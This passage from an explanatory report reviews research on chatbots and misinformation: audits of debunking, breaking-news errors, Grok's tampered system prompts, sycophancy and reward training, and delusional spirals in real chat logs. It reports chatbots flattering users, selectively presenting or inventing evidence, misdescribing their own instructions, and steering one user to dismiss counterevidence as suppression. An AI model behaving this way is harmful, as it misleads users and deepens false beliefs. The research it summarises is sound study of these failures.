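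To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse the claim or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the answers met this standard. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, for example, every chatbot replied that the premise was wrong.

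In the test, Meta AI treated an invented story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France as a real report by the magazine *Le Point*, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunking, which seems right, since many readers would have stopped before the caveat.

NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, counting only complete failures, in which a chatbot never challenged the story or every relevant link on the first page of search results repeated it. Chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, though Google's did much better than Microsoft Bing's. Someone who uses a search engine instead of a chatbot may therefore be more likely to find the story unchallenged.

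Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, produced a critical report. From February 2026, its reporters put neutral questions to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini about claims they were investigating. They asked just before publishing each fact-check and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Several models took an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane to be real. ChatGPT and Grok said a video of a fire in Glasgow showed one in Tel Aviv.

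These results are compatible because the two organisations asked about different things at different times. NPR's stories were text claims that NewsGuard had already investigated, some of them more than six months old. Full Fact asked its questions before its own correction existed, and 27 of the 33 early errors involved a picture or video. NPR also used the consumer products, while Full Fact reached the models through a developer connection (an API), which can lack features of the public apps.

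Full Fact also counted errors without reporting how many answers were correct, so its count of 39 doesn't give an error rate. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts, not the images or videos themselves, so a model may never have received the picture it was supposed to judge. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its public website debunked the same claims. These are fair objections to the test as a measure of ordinary use, but a model that can't open a picture still shouldn't confirm that it is genuine.

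The companies also disputed the favourable test. Google called NPR's questions rare and unrepresentative. Google may well be right, and the same objection applies to nearly all audits, since nobody outside the companies knows how often users ask such questions or how they phrase them.

Other results from the same summer are close to NPR's. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24 percent of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53 percent of the time, mainly because they often refused to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal leaves the user without a correction, but it doesn't add to the theory.

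The user's language also matters. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), leading chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods in 33 percent of answers to Mandarin questions and 24 percent of answers to the same questions in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference to the sources available in each language. Most of the audits used English, so they probably understate how often chatbots repeat falsehoods in languages with fewer reliable sources.

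None of these stories is quite a conspiracy theory. Many are false claims about who did what, with no secret plot. But they resemble the raw material in Starbird's case studies.

### Why breaking news is the hard case

Rumours usually appear before reliable reports. A witness can post a puzzling video within minutes, while a reporter may need hours to call officials and find out where it came from. Until then, a chatbot has little reliable information. Its training ended before the event, so it either answers from general knowledge or searches the web, where it may find mostly the rumour.

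Chatbots used to avoid part of this problem by declining to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35 percent of their answers in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier, while refusals fell from 31 percent to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to the addition of web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about current events but also exposed them to propaganda sites.

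The headline figure makes the decline look steeper than it was. Excluding refusals, the share of answers that repeated the falsehood rose from about 26 percent in 2024 to 35 percent. The share of all responses that neither refused nor repeated the falsehood also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. In January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), eleven chatbots repeated ten new false claims a little more than 28 percent of the time. The claims change with every audit, so the figures don't form a reliable trend.

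Even respectable sources can mislead a chatbot in the first days of a news story. In June 2025 a story spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux said its tracking data showed no flight entering Iranian airspace, but the British newspaper *The Telegraph* and an Australian news site had already carried the claim. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated it as fact, and concluded that their answers tend to reflect what is most widespread online. Checking only whether a source was generally trustworthy would not have prevented the mistake.

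Current chatbots can still be very accurate about the day's news when good reports exist. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on multiple-choice questions based on each day's BBC stories for two weeks in February 2026. Four got more than 90 percent right. In a separate one-day check without answer options, accuracy fell by about 16 points on average. When the researchers turned off web search for the questions about the United States and Canada, the chatbots got only 51 to 61 percent right. Over 70 percent of all errors arose because a chatbot found the wrong source or no useful source. When it found a correct one, it usually gave the correct answer.

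The researchers then added small falsehoods to questions about real events. For example, a BBC article described the nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and the altered question asked who the six survivors were. One of the answer options matched the article's description of the dead. The four chatbots tested this way had scored between 88 and 96 percent on ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70 percent and GPT-5 only 19 percent. In a further check, GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 20 percent.

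Chatbots resisted leading questions about famous theories but did worse here. This is probably because their training data includes many discussions of famous claims, such as that the CIA killed Kennedy, whereas nobody has written a rebuttal of a detail that a user has just misremembered. Suzgun and colleagues describe this failure as sycophancy in the search itself, because the model assumes the user's version of events is true and looks for material that fits it. They designed the questions to cause errors, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary users get wrong answers, though people caught up in a developing rumour often do have some details wrong.

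The wording of a question might have affected a chatbot's answer during the Sharpie rumour of November 2020. If an Arizona voter had asked "Do Sharpies spoil ballots?", the chatbot would have had a fair chance of finding the county's explanation. Asking why officials were handing out pens that cancelled votes might have led it to search for motives instead.

Chatbots' answers often improve after a fact-check is published. After Full Fact published its article on the Ryanair picture, every model that had been wrong corrected itself. But in other cases, two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission, and Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, only to deny that he was the mayor. A correction that takes a few days can also arrive after a community has moved on to its next piece of evidence.

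An instruction to debunk might help a chatbot respond to conspiracy theories that are still developing. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied the use of large language models against such theories in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. But the chatbot an ordinary user consults has no instruction to debunk.

### When the operator changes the instructions

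A chatbot's answers can also change overnight when the company running it changes its system prompt. This happened to Grok on 14 May 2025. For several hours, it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that there is an organised campaign to exterminate white South Africans, in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes Grok answering a question about a baseball player's statistics and then turning to attacks on white farmers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that other users had asked about wrestling or the changing name of HBO's streaming service. Many of these replies appeared in public threads on X, formerly Twitter.

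xAI explained that someone had changed the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, without authorisation. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that whoever did it had got around its review process for prompts. It promised stricter checks, a monitoring team working around the clock, and publication of Grok's system prompts so that anyone could read them.

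The company didn't name the person responsible, and outsiders have only its word that the change was unauthorised. The technical part of its explanation is more convincing, because the replies began suddenly and appeared under unrelated questions. That pattern fits a new standing instruction better than a gradual change in what people were asking.

Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject, SpaceDaily reported. But when CNBC asked whether xAI had programmed it to promote the claim, Grok denied it. A language model can produce a plausible account of its instructions whether or not the account is true, so users shouldn't rely much on a chatbot's explanation of why it expressed a view.

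In a second episode, in July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic tropes and white nationalist talking points, which xAI traced to a change that had been active for 16 hours. KEYT, a Californian television station, reported that Grok's instructions told it not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". The instructions named no conspiracy theory, but they also told Grok to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. A bot following that instruction is likely to sound like a conspiracist when it replies to one.

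Both episodes were so conspicuous that users noticed them within hours. A subtler instruction, such as treating a certain theory as an open question, could remain in place much longer. Suzgun and colleagues note that only Grok and Claude, of the five leading systems they examined, have default system prompts published in a form that researchers can quote. If one of the other three began to answer differently, an auditor could record the change but would struggle to tell whether the company had altered the model, the search engine or the instructions.

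## Why chatbots agree with users and what agreement does to belief

Ordinary training can make a chatbot agreeable without any tampering with its system prompt, because part of that training rewards answers that people like, and people often like to hear that they are right. Researchers have documented this cause fairly well, although they disagree about its strength. They know less about what agreement does to the user. The main experiments have used gun control, quarrels, number puzzles and economic decisions, so applying their results to conspiracy theories means reasoning by analogy.

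### How training comes to reward agreement

Human raters guide training by comparing answers, but they can't judge every answer a chatbot will write, so the company trains a second program, called a preference model, to score answers by predicting which ones the raters would pick. The chatbot then writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. If raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, the preference model can learn that preference, and training can then make the chatbot more likely to agree with users.

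In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic looked for evidence of each step, starting with five chatbots of the time. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the chatbots often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of the questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2.

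The researchers then examined 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic used in training. They had GPT-4 label the answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and calculated which ones best predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also preferred truthful answers.

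Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they wrote a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a reply that persuasively agreed with the user. The model scored the persuasive agreement above the bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred agreement in 45 percent of cases. Training on such scores would therefore usually reward a chatbot more for explaining why the Moon landings were real than for simply saying that they were.

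The evidence is mixed on whether optimizing answers with a preference model makes chatbots more sycophantic. When the researchers used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. But the same fault became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

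Newer work suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than it had appeared. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared three collections of human judgements. In the Anthropic collection, which Sharma and colleagues had also used, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent; the rest were ties. In Community Alignment, a collection of judgements from five countries, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 percent. Raters also often preferred agreement when the user was right, and a chatbot is not at fault for agreeing in those cases.

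The exceptions depended on who was rating. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, preferred the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users judging replies to their own questions, which may be why they favored agreement more.

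Companies also have AI models grade answers against written criteria, and training on those grades can make a chatbot more likely to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained one version of a small Llama model on criteria that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, and another on criteria that played those values down. After 1,000 training steps, the first version agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than the second. The researchers had chosen these values because they expected them to cause trouble. Values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

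### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI has described one such failure in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

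According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change in the update had looked helpful when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

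A thumbs-down on a correction comes from the person the chatbot has just contradicted, whereas the crowd workers in the comparisons that Sharma and colleagues studied judged replies to a misconception that somebody else was supposed to hold. A user who suspects that officials rigged an election could easily give a thumbs-down to a patient explanation of why they did not.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem because no test that could delay a release measured sycophancy. The automated tests went well, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' unease and released the update. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour stop a release.

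OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, and it called the explanation an early assessment. It did not blame the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data alone. Still, the episode shows that a widely used chatbot can become much more agreeable within a couple of days without anyone intending it. OpenAI did not report how the update affected users' beliefs.

### How much sycophancy remains

Tests published in 2026 still find that chatbots often side with users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reported that eleven models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49 percent more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of these posts, although the forum had decided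 that the writer was in the wrong in all of them. However, the models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which companies have since replaced.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Sycophancy did not rise from older models to newer ones. The average model was about as sycophantic as the chatbot in their main experiment, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning.

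Neither test used a chatbot that remembers its user, though ordinary users increasingly have one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models short messages that invited inappropriate agreement, with or without a profile of the fictional user. Putting the profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Including an earlier conversation also raised it, even when the conversation was a different person's, while a long neutral, analytical text slightly lowered it. Almost any kind of personal material seems to make a model more likely to agree when it shouldn't.

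OpenAI had been less sure, since it saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine leading models and found that personal details made them more emotionally accommodating. The effect on whether they kept an independent view depended on the role the model was playing. Somebody who has discussed the Kennedy assassination with a chatbot for months might get a softer answer than an auditor who asks it one question from a fresh account, and the audit would not detect the difference.

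### What agreement does to attitudes and judgement

Political attitudes are the closest this research has come to conspiracy beliefs. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, another with one told to validate their views, and a third with one told to question them. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

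People who talked to the validating chatbot came away with more extreme attitudes and felt more certain of them. The questioning chatbot had the opposite effect. Participants also thought the validating chatbot was unbiased and the questioning one was highly biased.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the separate effects of validation and one-sided facts, which an agreeable chatbot usually offers together. Some chatbots praised or criticised the participant's view without offering facts, while others supplied facts for one side. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and the validation accounted for people's enjoyment. If the same holds for conspiracy theories, a chatbot should do little harm by calling a suspicion "a great question" if it also explains why the suspicion is mistaken, but it could do a lot by mentioning only the facts in the theory's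 favour, even in a sober tone.

These results show that a chatbot told to take the user's side can harden a political attitude in a few minutes. They don't establish that ordinary ChatGPT does this, and Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect from the standard models. An opinion about gun control also depends partly on values, so it can become more extreme without the person getting any fact wrong, whereas a belief score measures whether someone thinks an event happened.

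Cheng and colleagues measured how people judged their own conduct. In two experiments with a total of 1,605 people, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the other group did, a 25 percent increase. They were also 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. The differences were roughly two to three times as large in the imagined quarrels.

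In their messages to the other person, 75 percent of participants apologised or admitted fault after the disapproving reply, compared with 50 percent after the sycophantic one. Experiments on sycophancy rarely measure anything this close to posting, though a private apology is very different from a public accusation.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the gap came from the sycophantic chatbot making people surer of themselves and how much came from the non-sycophantic one making them doubt themselves. A chatbot can also easily mislead someone about a quarrel because it gets only one side of the story, whereas it can check a claim about the Moon landings against a great deal of published evidence.

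Batista and Griffiths did use a question with a correct answer. In their number game, 557 people had three rounds to find the rule behind 2-4-6. The researchers tested three chatbots in addition to those that confirmed or contradicted the participant's guess. One offered random sequences of even numbers, another enthusiastically praised the participant, and the third was GPT-5.1 with no instructions beyond running the game.

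With random sequences, 29.5 percent of people found the rule. Only 5.9 percent found it with the default chatbot, about the same as the 8.4 percent who did with the chatbot that deliberately confirmed their guesses. From the first round to the last, confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 with the default chatbot but fell by 56.8 points with random sequences, because most people saw their guesses fail. With the flattering chatbot, 11.8 percent found the rule, more than with the default one, but each group had only about 110 people, so the difference may be due to chance. People needed examples that contradicted their guesses, which the default chatbot rarely gave them, and praise was not what stopped them from finding the rule.

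Batista and Griffiths also worked out what should happen to a population of such users. Suppose that 60 people in 100 start with the guess "increases by 2", 30 with "any increasing numbers" and 10 with "all even". Each person tells the chatbot their guess and gets back examples that fit it. The mathematics implies that each person grows surer, but the split stays, on average, at 60, 30 and 10 however long they continue, so the group gets no closer to the right answer. The model leaves out contact between users, so it can't be used to predict what happens when they discuss their guesses in a forum.

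The researchers point out that the game was abstract and nobody cared about the answer. Political beliefs might be harder to change, or chatbots might agree with them more readily because developers try to avoid giving offence. The chatbot also controlled all the evidence in the game. Someone wondering about a building that collapsed in 2001 can consult books, films and other people, but someone examining an obscure photograph may have only the chatbot, which puts them closer to the position of Batista and Griffiths's participants.

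### Evidence that agreement may do less than people fear

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the largest test of whether ordinary sycophancy distorts decisions, and got the opposite of what most experts predicted. Each of the 1,500 participants faced ten of 30 problems, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger or what to expect from the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then some decided alone, some decided after talking to a chatbot, and some decided after talking to a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic.

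With the ordinary chatbot, people who leaned towards sharing little and people who leaned towards sharing a lot ended up closer together, even though the chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. The gap narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual spread of people's choices. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had expected the groups to move apart, as they should if agreement pushes people further in the direction they already favour. The more sycophantic chatbot brought the groups together less, but did not drive them apart compared with having no chatbot.

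The most likely reason is that the chatbot told people things they didn't know. It made them somewhat more accurate on problems with a correct answer, and choices converged more when it stated more facts or gave a larger share of opposing arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who are used to chatbots discount the flattery and keep the information. Participants who used AI at least once a week did converge more. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic were also harder to mislead, though not immune.

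This is reassuring about people with mild doubts. Someone who half suspects that the Moon photographs are fake and asks an ordinary chatbot will probably get some sympathy and a good explanation of the shadows, and the sympathy is unlikely to outweigh the explanation. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had formed their leanings a minute or so earlier and had no reason to defend them. A committed believer already has a theory, asks questions that assume it, and may discount the explanation instead of the flattery.

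Batista and Griffiths, like Rathje and colleagues, point to the chatbot's choice of evidence as the source of the harm. In Batista and Griffiths's number game, the default chatbot kept supplying examples that fitted the user's guess. Conlon and Schwardmann's result is consistent with this, since their chatbot slanted its arguments but still included some from the other side. Whether an agreeable chatbot feeds a conspiracy theory may therefore depend more on whether it mentions the evidence against the theory than on how warmly it responds.

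A sycophantic chatbot can leave people no worse off than having no chatbot and still deprive them of a correction. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on two technical problems, one with a more sycophantic chatbot and one with a less sycophantic chatbot, and took a quiz before and after each. The less sycophantic chatbot turned more of their wrong beliefs into correct or neutral ones. For conspiracy theories, where a chatbot usually has good counterevidence, the missed correction could be the larger harm.

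### A friendly manner and false information

A chatbot can make a falsehood more believable without agreeing with anything the user has said. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested this with false health advice, in an experiment that McVerry (2026) describes in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. They told 477 participants they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and got a false answer in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

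People found the conversational version more credible, even when the information was absurd. Liao and Sundar argue that people are normally somewhat suspicious of machines because they think machines lack human intuition, and that a conversational manner weakens this suspicion. The experiment measured how credible people found the chatbot and its claims after a single answer. It didn't involve a conspiracy theory or a belief participants already held, and it didn't measure whether anyone still believed the claim about ginger a week later.

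Some participants could also click a button to verify the answer. A small warning icon made no difference by itself. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half did when clicking was optional. People who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, so clicking probably caused only part of the drop in trust.

Other researchers have found that friendliness matters less, or even backfires. Cheng and colleagues tested replies in a warm, human-sounding style and a neutral one, and the style made no significant difference to how much people thought they were in the right. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) found that sycophancy lowered trust when the chatbot was already friendly, because it seemed less authentic. These results are compatible with Liao and Sundar's. Someone judging their own quarrel knows the facts and mainly wants a verdict,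 while someone asking about cancer has to decide whether to believe a claim they can't assess. Many questions about conspiracy theories are more like the cancer question, since few people can judge for themselves how, for example, steel behaves in a fire.

### How much agreement users want

Cheng and colleagues argue that the market will keep chatbots sycophantic. Their participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues also chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones. A company that trains on ratings, or that wants people to return, has a reason to make its chatbot agree with them.

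The alternative in these experiments was a chatbot that disapproved of people or challenged them, which few people would choose. Conlon and Schwardmann instead compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering one. People found the flattering version less useful and less enjoyable and were, if anything, less keen to use it again. They seem to want a chatbot that is broadly supportive, but not ever more praise. That would also explain why the 102 models showed no upward trend, and perhaps why OpenAI's update did well in a small trial but lasted only a few days in public.

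So companies have some reason to keep chatbots about as agreeable as they are now, and less reason to make them more so. But these results are averages over people who weren't defending a conspiracy theory, and believers may want something different. Participants in the political experiments saw the chatbot that challenged them as biased. Someone who already thinks institutions lie could take a correction about vaccines or elections as proof that the chatbot is part of the conspiracy, and look for one that agrees.

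## How long conversations can drift into a false theory

The experiments on agreement were short, but some users spend weeks on a single idea. Batista and Griffiths gave people three rounds of their number game, and the median participant finished the study in 5.4 minutes. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was "trapped in a false universe". On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine, and he cut ties with his family.

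A delusional spiral is a conversation in which a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's claims until the user is confident of something false. The Human Line Project, a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI, has documented almost 300 such cases. Many commentators blame sycophancy, but a case history can't show whether the chatbot caused the belief or the user would have reached it anyway.

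### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether agreement alone could cause a spiral, even in a user who reasons perfectly. The simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are dangerous and starts out thinking both answers are equally likely. In the model, vaccines are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current beliefs. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so seven times out of ten.

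2. The chatbot privately looks at two new pieces of evidence, which the researchers compare to the day's headlines. Each one points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and towards the falsehood with probability 2/5.

3. The chatbot tells the user about one headline. In an impartial reply, it picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately. In a sycophantic reply, it says whatever will most increase her belief in the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent the headline.

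4. The user updates her belief and the next round begins.

The model's main setting is π (pi), the share of the chatbot's replies that are sycophantic. At 0 the chatbot is always impartial, and at 1 it is always sycophantic. The chatbot has no theory of its own, so if the user changes her mind, its sycophantic replies support her new opinion instead.

The user updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Expressed in odds, the rule is:

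new odds = old odds × (chance of this message if the theory is true ÷ chance of it if the theory is false)

A user who trusts the chatbot multiplies her odds on the false theory by 1.5 (3/5 ÷ 2/5) for each headline that favours it, and divides them by 1.5 for each headline against it. Starting from even odds, she passes 99 percent confidence once she has seen twelve more headlines for the theory than against it. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. They chose that threshold because somebody that confident might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

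An example with invented numbers shows where this reasoning goes wrong. Suppose someone gives even odds that a politician's sudden death was murder. A chatbot sends her five messages about it, and she thinks each one is twice as likely if the death was murder as if it wasn't. Her odds double five times, to 32 to 1, or about 97 percent confidence.

Now suppose the chatbot selected those messages only because they agreed with her, and could have found similar ones about almost any death. If it would always find a suspicious detail after a real murder, and would find one 95 percent of the time after a natural death, each message should have multiplied her odds that the death was a murder by only about 1.05. All five should have raised her estimate to only 56 percent. She did the arithmetic correctly but was mistaken about how the chatbot chose what to tell her.

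### What the simulations found

The researchers ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy. They first simulated naive users, who assume that the chatbot is impartial. When it was impartial, these users almost never spiralled. When one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became sure of the falsehood and the other half became sure of the truth. Those replies contained no information about vaccines, so the outcome depended on which opinion the user voiced early on.

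Invented headlines could have caused the spirals without any flattery, so the researchers simulated a chatbot that made up headlines at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the flattering chatbot at every level.

They then allowed the sycophantic chatbot to report only true headlines. Spirals became less common, but they still increased with the level of sycophancy. Under the model's settings, an impartial chatbot reports a headline that supports the false theory 40 percent of the time. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot chooses between two headlines, and when the user leans towards the theory, it can report a supporting one 64 percent of the time. The user therefore sees mostly evidence for the false theory, even though every headline is true.

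Finally, the researchers simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may flatter her and estimates from its replies how often it does. She spiralled much less often. A chatbot that flattered her in between one in ten and one in two replies still misled her more often than an impartial one did. Above that rate her risk fell, because constant flattery is easy to notice. Restricting the chatbot to true headlines did not remove the risk. The informed user was more vulnerable to selected truths than to inventions, probably because selection is harder to detect.

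However, Bayes' rule keeps the informed user's risk small. Someone who starts from even odds and correctly understands how the chatbot might behave can become 99 percent sure of a falsehood at most about one time in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues accept that some of the increases are slight, but argue that even these matter for a product with a billion users.

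### How real users differ from the simulated one

The model's user is an ideal reasoner but has no source of information except the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, since nobody reasons better than this user. But the limit applies only to people who are equally isolated. Someone who reasons badly but reads a newspaper, or mentions the theory to a sceptical relative, may be less likely to be misled than the ideal user.

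The evidence in the model is also weak, because each headline favours the truth by only three to two. The evidence that astronauts landed on the Moon is far stronger, and audits have found that chatbots usually present it. The model better fits a puzzling death or a rumour that is only hours old.

It is also unclear how sycophantic real chatbots are in the model's sense. As a rough guide, Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50 to 70 percent from a study by Fanous and others. According to Batista and Griffiths, that study found sycophancy in 58 percent of cases, but the chatbots switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 15 percent. These figures do not measure how often a chatbot selects evidence to suit its user.

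Other differences make real users more vulnerable than the simulated one. The simulated user sometimes voices the opposite opinion, which prompts the chatbot to support that side, but a committed believer seldom does this. The simulated user also receives new evidence in every round, while a real chatbot can repeat one point in five ways. A user who counts each version as new evidence will become too confident.

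Real people may also discount flattery less than the informed user does. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but kept spiralling. In several experiments, some people who noticed the flattery grew more sceptical, while others considered it valid or even welcome.

### What the logs of 19 harmful cases contain

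The best evidence about real delusional spirals comes from people who gave researchers their chat histories. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users. They found participants through an online survey, the Human Line Project and journalists who had reported on such cases. Where they could identify the model, most messages came from conversations with GPT-4o. One participant exchanged more than 121,000 messages with chatbots, and the longest conversation contained 5,067 messages.

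The team read samples of the logs and defined 28 features to look for, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings or a user describing something impossible as real. They then used a Gemini model to read every message, together with the three before it, and score from 0 to 10 how well each feature fitted. They counted a feature as present if its score passed a cutoff. The researchers also labelled 560 items themselves, and the model's labels matched their majority label 78 percent of the time.

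Averaged across participants, 65 percent of chatbot messages contained plain affirmation. In 37.5 percent, the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, as when it called one user's thought about software "the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". Reflective summaries, which restate what the user has said to signal understanding, appeared in 36.3 percent. The chatbots often combined the three by rephrasing an idea, extending it and telling the user how important it was.

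The two lower figures may be much too high. In the human check, the researchers confirmed only three of the nine messages the model had labelled as reflective summaries and four of the 13 labelled as grand significance. If those proportions held for all the messages, both true shares would be about 12 percent. But the check was very small, the human raters often disagreed about grand significance, and Moore and colleagues suspect that some of the human verdicts were wrong. The researchers confirmed a much higher proportion of the plain affirmation labels, 15 of 18.

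About half of the logs involved home-made scientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half involved the idea that the chatbot was sentient. A few included accusations of a plot. One user who believed the chatbot was sentient showed it articles and acquaintances' accounts that suggested it wasn't. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others had "worked very hard to suppress". Cassam describes believers who treat counterevidence as part of the plot, but in this case the interpretation came from the chatbot.

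These logs can't show how common spirals are. Participants came forward because they felt harmed, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. Nobody knows how many other people had similar conversations without being harmed. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary users, so it can't show whether 65 percent is an unusual amount of affirmation.

### Who was leading whom

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same 19 people's logs to study whether the chatbots had influenced the users or merely echoed them. They assumed that each delusional message makes later ones more likely and that this effect fades as the conversation continues. They then estimated how strongly, and for how long, each side's delusional messages affected the other side's later messages and its own.

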